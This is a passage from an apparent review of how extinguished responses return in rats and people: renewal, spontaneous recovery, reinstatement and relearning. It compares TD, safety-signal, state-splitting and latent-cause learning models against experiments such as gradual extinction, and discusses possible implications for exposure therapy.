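By 2011, several laboratories had found that rats resumed an extinguished lever press when they returned to the training chamber. This ABA renewal can be explained by the food the rats had received in that chamber, since a place associated with food can stimulate pressing. The same explanation does not work for AAB renewal, in which responding is trained and extinguished in one chamber and returns in another, but three research groups had looked for AAB renewal of lever pressing and found none.

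Bouton and colleagues therefore tested all three forms with the same method, comparing each rat's pressing inside and outside the extinction chamber. Across their four experiments, the counts were:

| Form of renewal | Rats tested | Rats that pressed more outside the extinction chamber |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 48 | 48 |
| AAB | 48 | 43 |
| ABC | 16 | 15 |

A TD learner could produce the ABA result if it treated each chamber as a separate state, because extinction in B would then leave the value of pressing in A unchanged. But it would show neither AAB nor ABC renewal, because the test chamber would be a new state in which pressing had no learned value. A state-splitting agent whose new states start at zero would fail for the same reason.

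More extinction did not remove renewal. In the AAB design, 16 rats had four half-hour sessions without food and another 16 had twelve. The rats with twelve sessions pressed less in both chambers at the test, which suggests that the extra sessions had some influence beyond the extinction chamber. But both groups pressed more in the new chamber than in the extinction chamber, and Bouton and colleagues found no sign that the increase was smaller after the longer extinction.

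Another experiment tested whether ABA renewal depends on the training chamber's own association with food. During extinction in B, 16 of the 32 rats also spent four extra sessions a day in A, with the lever withdrawn and no food. This should have weakened any direct association between A and food, yet these rats pressed as much in A during the test as the others. With the values used earlier, the exposure should have lowered the expected reward in A only from 0.55 to 0.45 under the safety-signal account, a difference that an experiment of this size could easily miss. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that renewal is mostly excitement at returning to a place associated with food.

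Renewed responding also resembles the specific behaviour the rats had learned. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats had a row of levers, but only the middle one earned food. Their presses clustered around that lever, then spread out during extinction. When the rats returned to the training chamber, both the pressing and its old pattern briefly came back.

### Whether actions and cues follow the same rules

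Extinction of lever pressing depends on context much as extinction of fear does, and leaving the extinction chamber is enough to bring back either response. The original learning differs more between the two, because moving rats to a new chamber immediately reduced pressing but usually leaves fear of a tone unchanged. This drop in pressing may explain part of the difference between ABA and AAB renewal, because AAB tests rats in a new chamber, where they would have pressed less even without extinction. Other laboratories found no drop, so it may depend on the apparatus.

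The context might also suppress an action directly. Bouton and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which Robert Rescorla trained rats to perform two actions for reward, then extinguished one during a light and the other during a noise. Each signal most strongly suppressed the action that had been extinguished during it. The safety-signal model can explain this only if it has features for combinations, as with cues extinguished in different chambers. A learner that keeps a separate value for each action in each state can reproduce the result without them if it treats the light and the noise as different states.

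*Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), a review, concludes that neither kind of extinction depends substantially on erasure. It attributes the decline in responding partly to prediction errors and partly to generalization decrement, in which an animal responds less because the situation without the outcome no longer resembles training. State-splitting and latent-cause models describe a similar process, but generalization decrement does not require the animal to infer hidden causes.

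Relapse outside the laboratory can go further than these tests show. A rat that presses again in a renewal test gets no reward, whereas a smoker who lights a cigarette in a new place gets the reward again, so for the smoker renewal may lead straight into relearning.

### The relative strength of the three forms

The safety-signal and latent-cause models both predict stronger ABA than ABC renewal, with AAB weakest. Using the values from earlier sections, and 20 training and 50 extinction trials for the latent-cause model of 2010, the expected outcome changes as follows between the extinction chamber and the test chamber:

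| Form | Safety signal | Latent cause, 2010 model |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.04 → 0.91 |
| ABC | 0.00 → 0.45 | 0.04 → 0.46 |
| AAB | 0.00 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.30 |

The latent-cause model shows almost no AAB renewal because it attributes all events in A to one cause and averages over them. Some experimental results are consistent with this. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* counted how often rats visited the place where a reward arrived. After training and extinction in one chamber, 12 rats made fewer visits in a new chamber than in the old one, the opposite of renewal. Bouton and colleagues cite a fear experiment by Tamai and Nakajima in which extended extinction abolished AAB renewal.

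But the models must also explain the results from the 43 lever-pressing rats. If the learner had inferred a separate cause for extinction in A, the expected outcome under the same formulas would rise from 0.27 in A to 0.46 in B. The latent-cause account can therefore produce AAB renewal, but only if something other than the chamber makes the learner infer a new cause. State splitting needs a similar trigger, and the values of its new states must also start above zero.

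The difference between ABA and ABC is less clear than the table implies. Charles and colleagues combined their two fear experiments (64 rats) and detected no difference in renewal on the first tone between rats returned to the training chamber and rats moved to a third chamber. However, the ABA rats had sessions in A without tones or shocks. In the safety-signal account, these sessions would remove A's small positive value and make the two forms equal. The latent-cause figures don't include those sessions, so the experiment doesn't directly test the gap between 0.91 and 0.46.

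### A new cue in the extinction chamber

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether the extinction chamber also reduces fear of other cues, as it would if it were a safety signal. Charles and colleagues tested this after their renewal tests. They paired a new sound, a series of clicks, with shock three times in another chamber, then played it without shock in the extinction chamber and in the renewal chamber. Three pairings produced a moderate level of freezing, which left room for it to rise or fall. In both experiments, the rats froze equally in the two chambers.

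This is a serious problem for the simplest safety-signal model. If the extinction chamber had a value of −0.5 and the clicks a value of 0.5, the rats should have expected no shock in the extinction chamber and a shock of 0.5 in the other. Paskewitz and colleagues' familiarity rule can reduce the chamber's inhibition, but a weaker safety signal should also produce less renewal. These rats showed strong renewal with no measurable inhibition.

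The model can avoid this problem if most of the negative value belongs to the combination of the tone and the chamber. Such a context, which learning theorists call a negative occasion setter, signals that one particular cue will go unpaired but gives no information about other cues. Bouton prefers this explanation, as do Charles and colleagues. However, an account that assigns nearly all the inhibition to the combination is hard to distinguish from one in which the rat uses the chamber to determine which meaning of the tone applies.

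Latent-cause models do not automatically pass the test either. In the 2010 model, the extinction chamber is evidence for the cause that produced the extinction trials, whatever sound the rat hears, so some safety should carry over to the clicks. But in the ABA experiment, the rats had spent just as long in the comparison chamber without shock, which would give them a similar reason to feel safe there. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the latent-cause model than against the simple safety signal.

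### Spontaneous recovery over two weeks

Quirk gave rats seven pairings of a tone with shock and, one hour later, 20 tones without shock. He tested the rats 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days later. Freezing increased gradually with the delay and reached 100% of its earlier level by day 10. A comparison with rats that had no extinction showed that fear had not simply grown stronger with time. Although the fear had returned completely, it extinguished faster the second time.

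Plain TD learning predicts neither the recovery nor its gradual course. The safety-signal model predicts recovery once Paskewitz and colleagues let negative values fade, and a suitable fading rate can spread the recovery over any number of days. The model also explains why the second extinction is faster. If the chamber's inhibition has gone and the tone's value is 0.5, then at α = 0.1 the expected shock falls below 0.1 after 8 tones, compared with 11 when the tone's value was 1. In this account, the second extinction is faster because the animal unlearned part of the tone's value during the first. Quirk instead took the faster extinction as a sign that a separate memory of extinction had survived.

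The complete return of freezing may not contradict a model in which the expected shock can recover only to 0.5, because freezing has a maximum. If an expectation of 0.5 is enough to make a rat freeze fully, it will freeze just as much whether half or all of the old value has returned. Similarly, a partial return of freezing does not measure how much of the value survived.

The recovery in Quirk's experiment is harder for the 2017 latent-cause model to explain. In that model, the weight of a trial declines as 1/time. Extinction began only an hour after training, so a day later the trials of both phases have almost equal weight. With seven training trials, 20 extinction trials and c = 0.1, the training cause has a prior probability of 25% after both one day and ten days. The model therefore predicts too little recovery, and nearly all of it on the first day. Assuming that freezing reaches its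 maximum at 0.25 would correct the amount of recovery but not explain its slow rise.

To explain spontaneous recovery, a state-splitting model needs a reason for the old state to return with time. The model of Redish and colleagues includes the time since the last reward among its observations, but this time grows during the delay, which makes the test less like training. The model would need either another observation that drifts back towards its training value or a memory of the extinction state that fades.

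Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, avoid the ceiling of 0.5 by removing unlearning. In their model, a missing shock leaves the cue's link to fear unchanged and strengthens a link between the extinction context and a safety memory specific to that cue. The context links fade between trials but the cue links do not, so fear can recover completely. Since each safety memory works only when its own cue is present, the model also fits the results of the click tests. However, it cannot account for evidence that extinction sometimes weakens the original learning.

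Fear of a place recovers too, and this creates a separate problem for the safety-signal account. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, rats learned to fear a chamber where they had been shocked. They had a half-hour extinction session there the next day, and a test the day after that. Tests one to four weeks later showed that extinction had suppressed the fear only temporarily. The chamber is itself the feared cue. Its value falls from 1 towards 0, and no second cue is present to become negative, so the model has no inhibition that could fade. To explain the recovery, it needs an additional feature that appears only in extinction.

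Results in people are less consistent. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* describes one study in which fear returned much more strongly a week after extinction than on the same day, as measured by expectation of shock, sweating and startle response. Two reports on the same data set found no clear return after 48 hours. *Spontaneous Recovery*, a review of the wider literature, calls the evidence on what determines recovery sparse and mixed, and suggests that the effect has several sources. A model that explains recovery by one mechanism may therefore account for only some of the experiments.

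### Reinstatement and the value of a place

Reinstatement of lever pressing depends on the chamber, as reinstatement of fear does. Bouton and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Baker, Steinwald and Bouton in which spending time in the chamber without food, after the free pellets, reduced reinstatement in rats. Similar exposure to the training chamber had no detectable effect on ABA renewal, so the two forms of relapse seem to depend on context in different ways.

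Reinstatement may be the safety-signal model's best result, since the model predicts both the effect and its dependence on place without modification. It can also explain why later exposure to the chamber weakens the effect, if the free outcomes have raised the chamber's value above zero. However, Bouton and colleagues think there is little evidence that cues and contexts add their values together. The chamber's association with shock might instead remind the rat of training.

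In the 2010 latent-cause model, a shock given in B without the tone is more likely to come from the training cause than from the extinction cause, even though training took place in A. After the first such shock, the training cause has a posterior probability of 59%. If the learner attributes four such shocks to the training cause, that cause becomes a little more plausible in B, and the expected shock after the tone rises from 0.04 to 0.09. After four shocks in a third chamber, the expected shock is 0.03. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect and its dependence on place, but with these settings the effect is very small.

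State splitting could explain reinstatement because the agent tracks the time since the last reward. Free food makes that time short again, as it was in training, so the old state becomes a better match. Whether the match improves enough for the agent to return to that state depends on how much weight it gives to the time since the last reward.

### Fast and slow relearning

The mice tested by Jeong and colleagues relearned quickly or slowly, depending on what else was rewarded during extinction. Fast relearning also occurs when the chamber itself is the cue. In *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, rats had 2 or 12 extinction sessions in a chamber where they had been shocked, and both groups quickly learned to fear it again. In a second experiment, with 3 or 6 sessions, fear returned quickly only in the chamber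 where the rats were shocked again.

Neither plain TD learning nor the simple safety-signal model can explain why relearning is still so fast after 12 extinction sessions, because in both models nothing would stop the chamber's value from approaching zero. A threshold that stops learning would help both. Models that keep the old value elsewhere can explain the fast relearning more easily, since the animal can infer from the new shock that the old situation is back.

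The speed of relearning depends on the model. In one example, the 2017 latent-cause model is given 20 training trials followed by 20 extinction trials, all one time step apart. If the learner attributes each new shock to the training cause, the expected shock rises from 0.16 at the end of extinction to 0.55 after three shocks. For a new cue learned at α = 0.1, the expected shock doesn't pass 0.5 until the seventh shock. Relearning is fast in the 2017 model because recent trials have the most weight, which is not true of the 2010 model.

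Cases in which relearning is slower than first learning favour the 2010 model's equal weighting of trials, or a learner that pays less attention to familiar cues. The familiarity rule of Paskewitz and colleagues would produce slow relearning after many extinction trials, when the tone has become very familiar. They also describe a case with a different cause, in which rats received extra shocks without the tone during extinction. These rats were slow to relearn fear of the tone, but they were also slow to learn about a new cue. The chamber probably already predicted shock, which left less prediction error to drive learning about either cue. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of erasure unless the animals learn about a new cue at normal speed.

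### Extinction minutes after training

Myers, Ressler and Davis make the most direct claim of unlearning in *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*. They began extinction 10 minutes, 1 hour, 24 hours or 72 hours after rats learned to fear a cue. Rats with the longer delays showed moderate to strong renewal, reinstatement and spontaneous recovery, while those that began within an hour showed little or none. Barad (2006), in *Is extinction of fear erasure or inhibition?*, adds that fear did not return in any of the three tests after a 10-minute delay, and that after an hour only spontaneous recovery was statistically significant.

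Myers and colleagues had a biological reason to expect this. Learning strengthens connections between neurons in the amygdala, a brain region central to fear. Some patterns of stimulation can reverse the strengthening, but only soon after it occurs. Barad also cites drug experiments in which blocking a type of calcium channel prevented extinction that began an hour or more after training, but not extinction that began immediately. He concluded that early extinction erases the original learning, while late extinction inhibits it.

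The latent-cause model of 2017 predicts a similar pattern for a different reason. An event minutes after training probably has the same cause as training, while one days later may not. With 20 training trials treated as a single moment, time in days, c = 0.1 and the first missing shock 260 times as probable under a new cause, the numbers are:

| Delay before extinction | Prior odds against a new cause | Posterior of a new cause |
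|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 28,800 to 1 | 1% |
| 1 hour | 4,800 to 1 | 5% |
| 24 hours | 200 to 1 | 56% |
| 72 hours | 67 to 1 | 80% |

After a short delay, the learner unlearns by attributing the missing shock to the old cause and lowering that cause's value. After a long delay, it mostly preserves that value. Plain TD learning predicts no difference because its update does not depend on the delay.

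However, later experiments mostly failed to confirm the result. *Expression of renewal is dependent on the extinction-test interval* used a burst of noise as the cue and freezing as the measure, whereas Myers and colleagues had used a light and the startle response. Renewal occurred whether extinction came 10 minutes or 24 hours after training. It was absent only when testing came 10 minutes after extinction, which suggests that the timing of the test matters more than the timing of extinction.

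Other work found instead that early extinction is less durable. In *early extinction after fear conditioning*, extinction soon after training suppressed fear briefly in every context, but the long-term effect was poor even when extinction began six hours after training. Charles and colleagues describe an experiment by Woods and Bouton in which fear fell faster when extinction began after 10 minutes than after 24 hours, but recovered more. They report that researchers now generally accept that early extinction is less durable. This is consistent with Quirk's results in rats, where fear recovered completely after extinction that began within an hour.

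*Long-term maintenance of immediate or delayed extinction* (Johnson, Escobar and Kimble, 2010) found that rats showed less spontaneous recovery after immediate than after delayed extinction when tested after a relatively long time, but more when tested sooner. The original finding may therefore hold under some conditions, but it does not establish that early extinction erases fear. Its poor replication record is also a problem for the latent-cause calculation, which predicts more unlearning at short delays whatever the cue or the measure.

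Repeated extinction may also cause unlearning. *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms* reports that inhibition dominated after a single extinction session and erasure after repeated ones. After several sessions, destroying the amygdala cells that maintain the inhibition no longer had an effect. This is stronger evidence of erasure than a weak return of fear, because it shows that the suppression no longer depended on those cells, although another inhibitory circuit might have taken over. However, the rats that received 12 sessions quickly relearned their fear of a chamber. Repeated extinction can make suppression less dependent on inhibition and still leave enough of the old learning to speed the return of fear.

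### Four models against the evidence

These data show that plain TD learning is not a complete account of extinction. It fails to predict any form of relapse that occurs without a new pairing, and the head start it predicts in relearning is far smaller than the savings in fast cases. The data alone are not enough to choose among the other three models. In all three, the old value can survive extinction, and each model needs at least one addition to cover the main findings. The click tests are evidence against the simplest safety-signal model, but reinstatement fits that model better than it fits the 2010 latent-cause model. Quirk's recovery curve fits the 2017 latent-cause model poorly. In the table, "predicts" means that the model produces the direction of the effect without an addition.

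| Phenomenon | Plain TD, one state per cue | Context as inhibitor | State splitting | Latent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA renewal | Fails | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
| ABC renewal | Fails | Predicts | Needs new states to start above zero | Predicts |
| AAB renewal | Fails | Predicts | Needs a split within one chamber and a starting value above zero | Needs a new cause within one chamber |
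| Spontaneous recovery | Fails | Needs fading inhibition, and a further feature for fear of a place | Needs time to restore the old state | Needs old trials to lose weight |
| Reinstatement that depends on place | Fails | Predicts | Needs the outcome to restore the old state | Predicts, but weakly in the 2010 model |
| Fast relearning | Small head start only | Small head start only | Predicts if the agent recognizes the old state | Needs recent trials to count more |
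| Slow relearning | Fails | Needs slower learning about familiar cues | Needs an addition | Predicts if one cause covers both phases |

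## Gradual extinction and retrieval before extinction: can the old value be changed?

According to latent-cause models, the old value survives extinction because the sudden loss of the outcome leads the learner to infer a new cause. An experimenter should therefore be able to change the old value by making extinction more like training. Each prediction error would have to be large enough to change the old value, but too small to lead the learner to infer a new cause.

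### Fewer shocks instead of none

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this prediction in rats. They first played three 20-second tones, each ending with a half-second shock. A day later, in the same chamber, every rat heard 24 more tones. One group had standard extinction, with no further shocks, while the other two received five shocks each on different schedules:

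| Group | Tones that ended with shock | Rats in recovery experiment | Rats in reinstatement experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 16 | 8 |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Gradual reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 15 | 12 |

The group sizes add up to 79, although the article gives a total of 75 rats. The last nine tones ended without shock for every rat, so that fear could fall to a similar level in all groups before the tests.

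In the first experiment, the test for spontaneous recovery came 30 days after extinction. In the second, the rats received two shocks without the tone a day after extinction, and the test for reinstatement followed a day later. Each test consisted of four tones without shock. The rats spent these average shares of the tone freezing:

| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After shocks alone |
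|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Gradual reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

In both experiments, the gradual group differed significantly from the other two groups combined in freezing at the test and in the change in freezing since the end of extinction.

The effect on spontaneous recovery was modest. Freezing rose by 4 points in the standard group and fell by 8 in the gradual group, but half of that 12-point difference comes from the gradual group's higher level at the end of extinction. Standard extinction worked better in the short term. One day after extinction, Gershman and colleagues played four tones, and the standard group froze less than either of the other groups.

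The effect on reinstatement was larger, but the standard group had only eight rats. The gradual group also froze less before the tone, so these rats may have been less afraid of the chamber as well as the tone. In a correction to the article (*Corrigendum*), Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) kept the conclusion that fear was greater in the standard and reverse groups.

### One shock, ten trials later

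The gradual and reverse schedules had the same number of shocks, and their first and last shocks came on the same trials. They differed by a single shock, which came on the third tone in the gradual schedule and on the thirteenth in the reverse schedule. As a result, the gaps between shocks grew from two trials to five in the gradual schedule and shrank from five to two in the reverse schedule. Comparing the two groups suggests that occasional shocks during extinction reduce relapse only if they become rarer.

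This result is difficult for models with a single value for the tone, which predict more fear after more shocks. Suppose the tone starts extinction with a value of 1 and α = 0.1. After the 24 trials, its value would be:

| Group | Plain TD | Context as safety signal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Gradual | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Gradual reverse | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Both models predict the least remaining fear in the standard group. In the safety-signal model, each trial changes the values of the tone and the chamber by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 1 whatever the schedule. Once the rat stops expecting shock, the tone's value must therefore be about 0.5. Extra shocks without the tone can reduce this remaining value, as in the experiment by Rauhut and colleagues, but shocks that follow the tone cannot.

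The 2010 latent-cause model has a different problem. It does not use the order of trials. By the end of extinction, 8 of the 27 tones had ended with shock in both the gradual and the reverse group. If the learner attributes all the tones to one cause, its estimate of the probability of shock is (8 + 1)/(27 + 2), or 0.31, in either group. The model could not explain the difference between these two groups, which was the most important comparison in an experiment designed to test latent-cause inference.

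### Four added assumptions

Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, built a version of the model that reproduces the order of the three groups. It assigns all of the gradual group's trials to one cause, whose predicted shock falls during extinction. For the other two groups, it assigns the trials with shock to one cause and the trials without shock to another. Only the first of these causes predicts much shock, and it remains available at the test. To get this result, they added four assumptions, then removed each in turn to see which results the model could no longer reproduce.

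The first is that old trials lose weight exponentially with time, but every old cause keeps a small minimum weight. With this minimum, both causes are about equally probable after 30 days, and fear returns if one of them is dangerous. Exponential decay alone would not produce this recovery. The model also showed no spontaneous recovery when trials lost no weight over time.

The second assumption makes the order of trials matter. Each cause predicts shock with a Rescorla-Wagner value instead of a simple average, so recent trials count more. The learning rate α is 0.4 on trials with a shock and 0.2 on trials without one. If shocks become rarer, the value falls, and later missing shocks are less surprising. With these settings, the outcomes of the 24 extinction trials are about 2.4 times as probable under a single cause in the gradual order as in the reverse order. Separate causes for shock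 and no shock explain both orders equally well, apart from the timing of the trials.

A factor of 2.4 is small, so a learner that kept both explanations in mind would behave similarly after either schedule. The third assumption is therefore that the learner commits to the most probable explanation between sessions and forgets that it was uncertain. Song and colleagues suggest that memories strengthening during rest or sleep could have this effect. When they removed the assumption, fear barely returned in the reverse group.

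The last assumption is that, on each trial, the simulated rat has a 70% chance of repeating what it did on the previous one. Without this tendency, the simulated rats inferred the safe cause and stopped freezing after a single tone without shock at the test, which the real rats did not do.

Song and colleagues show that their model needs all four assumptions, but they don't show that rats learn this way. They adjusted the model's parameters to match the experiment, and the results are sensitive to the concentration parameter, c. At c = 0.2, the model reproduces the pattern. At 0.15, it infers one cause for the reverse group, so fear does not return in that group, and at 0.5 it infers two causes for every group. The model also gets the size of the changes wrong. It predicts no overall change in freezing for the reverse group, but that group's freezing increased.

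The third assumption has some independent support. Urcelay, Wheeler and Miller found in 2009 that nine extinction trials led to less spontaneous recovery and renewal when they were spread over three sessions than when they were given in one. In the model, evidence for a second cause builds up during a long session. After three trials a single cause is still more probable, so the learner commits to it. Song and colleagues reproduced the result, though they had to lower c to 0.05. They also propose a new test in which extinction, reminder shocks and testing all take place in one day. With less time to commit to two causes, rats in the reverse group should show less fear.

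Rescorla and Heth, however, found in 1975 that gradual extinction protected rats from reinstatement less well than standard extinction. Song and colleagues suggest that the 0.5-milliampere reminder shocks were too weak for the rats to find unpleasant. This is possible, but the 2013 experiments produced fear with shocks of only 0.7 milliamperes.

### Surprise or attention

Paskewitz and colleagues explain gradual extinction without latent causes. In their account, the early shocks keep the rat attending to the tone, and this attention allows extinction to change the old value. In latent-cause models the old value also changes, but because the rat fails to notice a new situation.

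It is less clear that attention can explain the difference between the gradual and reverse groups. After the first shock, the reverse group heard four tones in a row without shock, which might have shifted attention to the chamber. But this group then received three shocks from the tenth tone through the fifteenth, compared with two in the gradual group, and those should have shifted attention back to the tone. The prediction depends on how quickly attention shifts in each direction.

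Experiments with progressively weaker shocks separate the two explanations better. In the six rat experiments in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues paired a tone four times with a 0.8-milliampere shock. For the next three days, the gradual group heard eight tones a day that ended with shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and finally 0.1 milliamperes, while the standard group heard the tones alone. Both groups then had one to six days of tones alone before the tests, which came at least two weeks later.

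With only eight rats in most groups, results varied between experiments. In the second and third experiments, gradual extinction significantly reduced reinstatement but not spontaneous recovery, while in the fourth it reduced recovery but not reinstatement. When Kennedy and colleagues pooled all six experiments, the 46 rats with gradual extinction showed clearly less spontaneous recovery than the 47 with standard extinction.

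One control group received the same shocks as the gradual group, but with the three strengths in a jumbled order. These rats showed as much reinstatement as those with standard extinction. In another control group, the shocks dropped straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamperes and stayed there for three days. This group had no protection against spontaneous recovery.

If it were enough for the tone to keep predicting shock, both control groups should have benefited too. The attention account could still explain the jumbled group, since the tone predicts less well when the strength of the shock is unpredictable, and the rats might pay less attention to it. The group that received only the weakest shock would be harder to explain this way, because for those rats the tone was a perfectly reliable signal.

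The latent-cause explanation assumes that moving from a strong shock to a weaker one produces a smaller error than moving to none. A reviewer asked for direct evidence of this, and Kennedy and colleagues explained in their published reply that the usual test requires each rat to experience both kinds of error, which would affect whether the rat inferred a new situation. They therefore infer the size of the error from the procedure.

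Work with other shock strengths partly supports this inference. In 2020, Popik and colleagues trained rats with 0.5-milliampere shocks, then moved straight to 0.1 milliamperes, and found less renewal and spontaneous recovery than after standard extinction. Kennedy and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the smaller drop in shock strength. However, in an earlier experiment, Kehoe and White gradually reduced the strength of the outcome, and rabbits' learned blinks still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the rabbits may have felt the gradual change as abrupt, but nobody appears to have tested this.

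### When gradual extinction makes relapse worse

Gradual extinction should fail if something else leads the learner to infer that the situation is new. Kennedy and colleagues moved some rats to a different chamber between training and extinction in their fifth experiment, and waited three weeks before starting extinction for some rats in their sixth. Either change reversed the result, so that rats showed more spontaneous recovery after gradual than after standard extinction.

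A latent-cause learner could behave this way. If it has already inferred a new cause because of the new place or the delay, the weaker shocks no longer help revise the old value. Instead, it learns from them that the tone is dangerous in the new situation too.

The reversal counts against one model of this type, Cochran and Cisler's 2019 model, which Kennedy and colleagues used for their predictions. In that model, only errors about the outcome can create a new state, so neither a change of place nor a delay should have removed the benefit. The 2017 latent-cause model lets time affect the inference and the 2010 model lets place affect it, but neither includes both as published.

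### Retrieval before extinction

Another procedure is meant to change the old value by reminding the learner of it first. *The computational nature of memory modification* traces the idea to a 1968 experiment by Misanin and colleagues, who gave rats an electric shock to the brain a day after fear training. The shock reduced the fear only if the rats had just encountered the feared cue again. In 2000, Nader and colleagues produced a similar loss of fear by injecting the amygdala with a drug that blocks protein synthesis soon after such a reminder. Many researchers concluded that retrieving a memory makes it unstable until the brain stores it again, a process they call reconsolidation.

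Monfils and colleagues (2009), in rats, and Schiller and colleagues (2010), in people, reported that a reminder could make extinction more lasting without drugs. They presented the feared cue once, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then began extinction. These subjects later showed less fear than subjects who had extinction without the reminder and pause. This is puzzling because the reminder is a cue without the outcome, like every extinction trial that follows.

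In the 2017 latent-cause model, the pause matters because it gives the learner time for more rounds of inferring which cause was active and updating that cause's value. Suppose the reminder is the tone from the earlier example, which is worth 0.8 and sounds without shock, and that another tone then comes without shock. Ignoring any further loss of weight during the pause, the old cause now has a posterior probability of about 60% if the learner completed one round after the reminder, and 76% if it completed three. A learner with more time after the reminder is therefore more likely to revise the old value during extinction.

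The reminder helps only if the first missing shock is not too surprising. If the tone's value is 1, three rounds raise the old cause's posterior only from 12% to 16%, so the learner infers a new cause with or without the pause. This agrees with Suzuki and colleagues (2004), who found that stronger memories are harder to modify after retrieval. They found the same for older memories, which the model can explain because trials lose weight over time.

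### Explaining an effect that may not be reliable

Luyten and Beckers tried to replicate the retrieval-extinction effect in rats in 2017, and Chalkia and colleagues tried in people in 2020, but neither team found the effect. These failures make it doubtful that one reminder and a short pause are enough to change an old value under ordinary conditions. They do not prove that the original results were due to chance, because unnoticed differences in method could explain why the results differed.

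A simulation of the effect is therefore weak evidence for the 2017 model, since other theories of reconsolidation also predict the effect. If the effect is not real, a model that always produced it would be wrong, but the 2017 model produces it for a tone worth 0.8 and hardly at all for a tone worth 1. Experimenters cannot observe that value directly, so they could attribute any failed replication to training that was too strong.

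The model's flexibility would be an advantage if the model correctly predicted when the reminder helps. An experiment could test this by varying both training strength and the length of the pause, with enough animals in each group to detect an interaction. The model predicts that the reminder should help after moderate training but do little after strong training. If the reminder failed at every training strength, that would count against the model's explanation of retrieval, but latent-cause inference could still explain renewal, which does not depend on that explanation.

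Gradual extinction has better support. A second laboratory has found the effect in rats with a different procedure, and the jumbled and weak-shock groups were controls for specific alternative explanations. Before Kennedy and colleagues published, Song and colleagues had also predicted that progressively weaker shocks would prevent relapse if the change was gradual at the start of extinction. But the direct comparison of gradual and reverse schedules in rats comes from the 2013 experiments, and the four added assumptions depend heavily on that comparison.

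### Evidence from people

Results in people are mixed. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, trained 31 participants with pictures of a spider and a scorpion and an unpleasant blast of air. The blasts then either stopped or became gradually rarer, and participants were tested for reinstatement on the second day. Song and colleagues report that gradual extinction reduced the later startle response but made no difference to sweating or participants' stated expectations. Startle may be more sensitive to fear than a stated expectation, but using three measures also raises the chance that one will show a difference.

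*The effect of gradual extinction training* reviews other human studies with occasional outcomes during extinction. Some found slower relearning or less spontaneous recovery. Quintero and colleagues found no benefit from a gradual schedule, and Lipp and colleagues found that occasional outcomes slowed or prevented extinction. These disagreements are hard to interpret because the studies spaced the outcomes differently and tested different kinds of relapse.

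### What this could mean for therapy

In exposure therapy, people face what they fear and the harm they expect does not happen. Michelle Craske and colleagues recommend making the difference between the expected and actual outcome as large as possible, so that patients form a strong new association with safety. According to the latent-cause account, this may leave the old fear intact. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2025) describes two possible ways to prevent relapse. A therapist could use smaller surprises to revise the old cause, or use large ones to create a safe cause and then repeat exposure in many places until the patient infers the safe cause almost everywhere.

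Producing fear at the start of a session may not be enough for the first approach to work. Berwian and colleagues describe a person who was bullied and now fears strangers. During an exposure exercise near the clinic, the person feels afraid, meets someone friendly, and concludes that people near the clinic are nice. The old cause produced the fear, but the person assigned what they learned to another cause, so meeting strangers elsewhere remains frightening.

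Many therapists already work gradually, starting with mildly feared situations and moving to worse ones. In gradual extinction, by contrast, the situation stays the same and the harm becomes rarer or weaker. A therapist can sometimes arrange a mild version of a feared outcome, such as an awkward conversation, but cannot do so for a car crash. Starting with a mildly feared situation may still keep prediction errors small, though the rat experiments did not test this.

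Kennedy and colleagues found that the advantage of gradual over standard extinction reversed in rats when extinction began long after training or took place somewhere else. Patients often start therapy long after a fear began, and in a different place, so we may learn little about old fears from procedures that work a day after training in the same chamber.

The best approach may also differ between people. Berwian and colleagues predict that patients who readily infer new causes will improve quickly but relapse more often, while those who revise old causes will improve slowly and keep their gains. If so, how quickly a patient improves during therapy would be a poor guide to how long the improvement lasts. The 2026 paper *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* found evidence that clinical groups differ from healthy people, particularly in post-traumatic stress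 disorder, but the results for anxiety were mixed.

Berwian and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses and advise against using the modified treatments in clinics before researchers have tested them. A useful trial would randomly assign patients to exposure with small or large surprises and follow both groups for months after their fear had declined.

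## Individual model fits and dopamine recordings

Berwian and colleagues predict that some patients infer new causes while others revise old ones. This prediction is about individuals, but nearly all the relapse data are group averages, which can hide how each animal learned. Suppose that on every trial without reward, each animal has a 10% chance of deciding that the situation has changed, and that it responds fully until it decides this and not at all afterwards. After n trials, the average response of a large group is 0.9ⁿ of its starting level, which is exactly the curve of a Rescorla-Wagner learner with α = 0.1. A smooth average can therefore come from a group in which no animal unlearned anything.

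### One model for eleven effects

The learner in Cochran and Cisler's *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* (2019) has several latent states, each with its own Rescorla-Wagner values. After every trial, it raises its belief in the states that predicted the outcome well, then changes each state's values in proportion to that state's prediction error and the updated belief in that state. It adds a new state after a run of poorly predicted outcomes.

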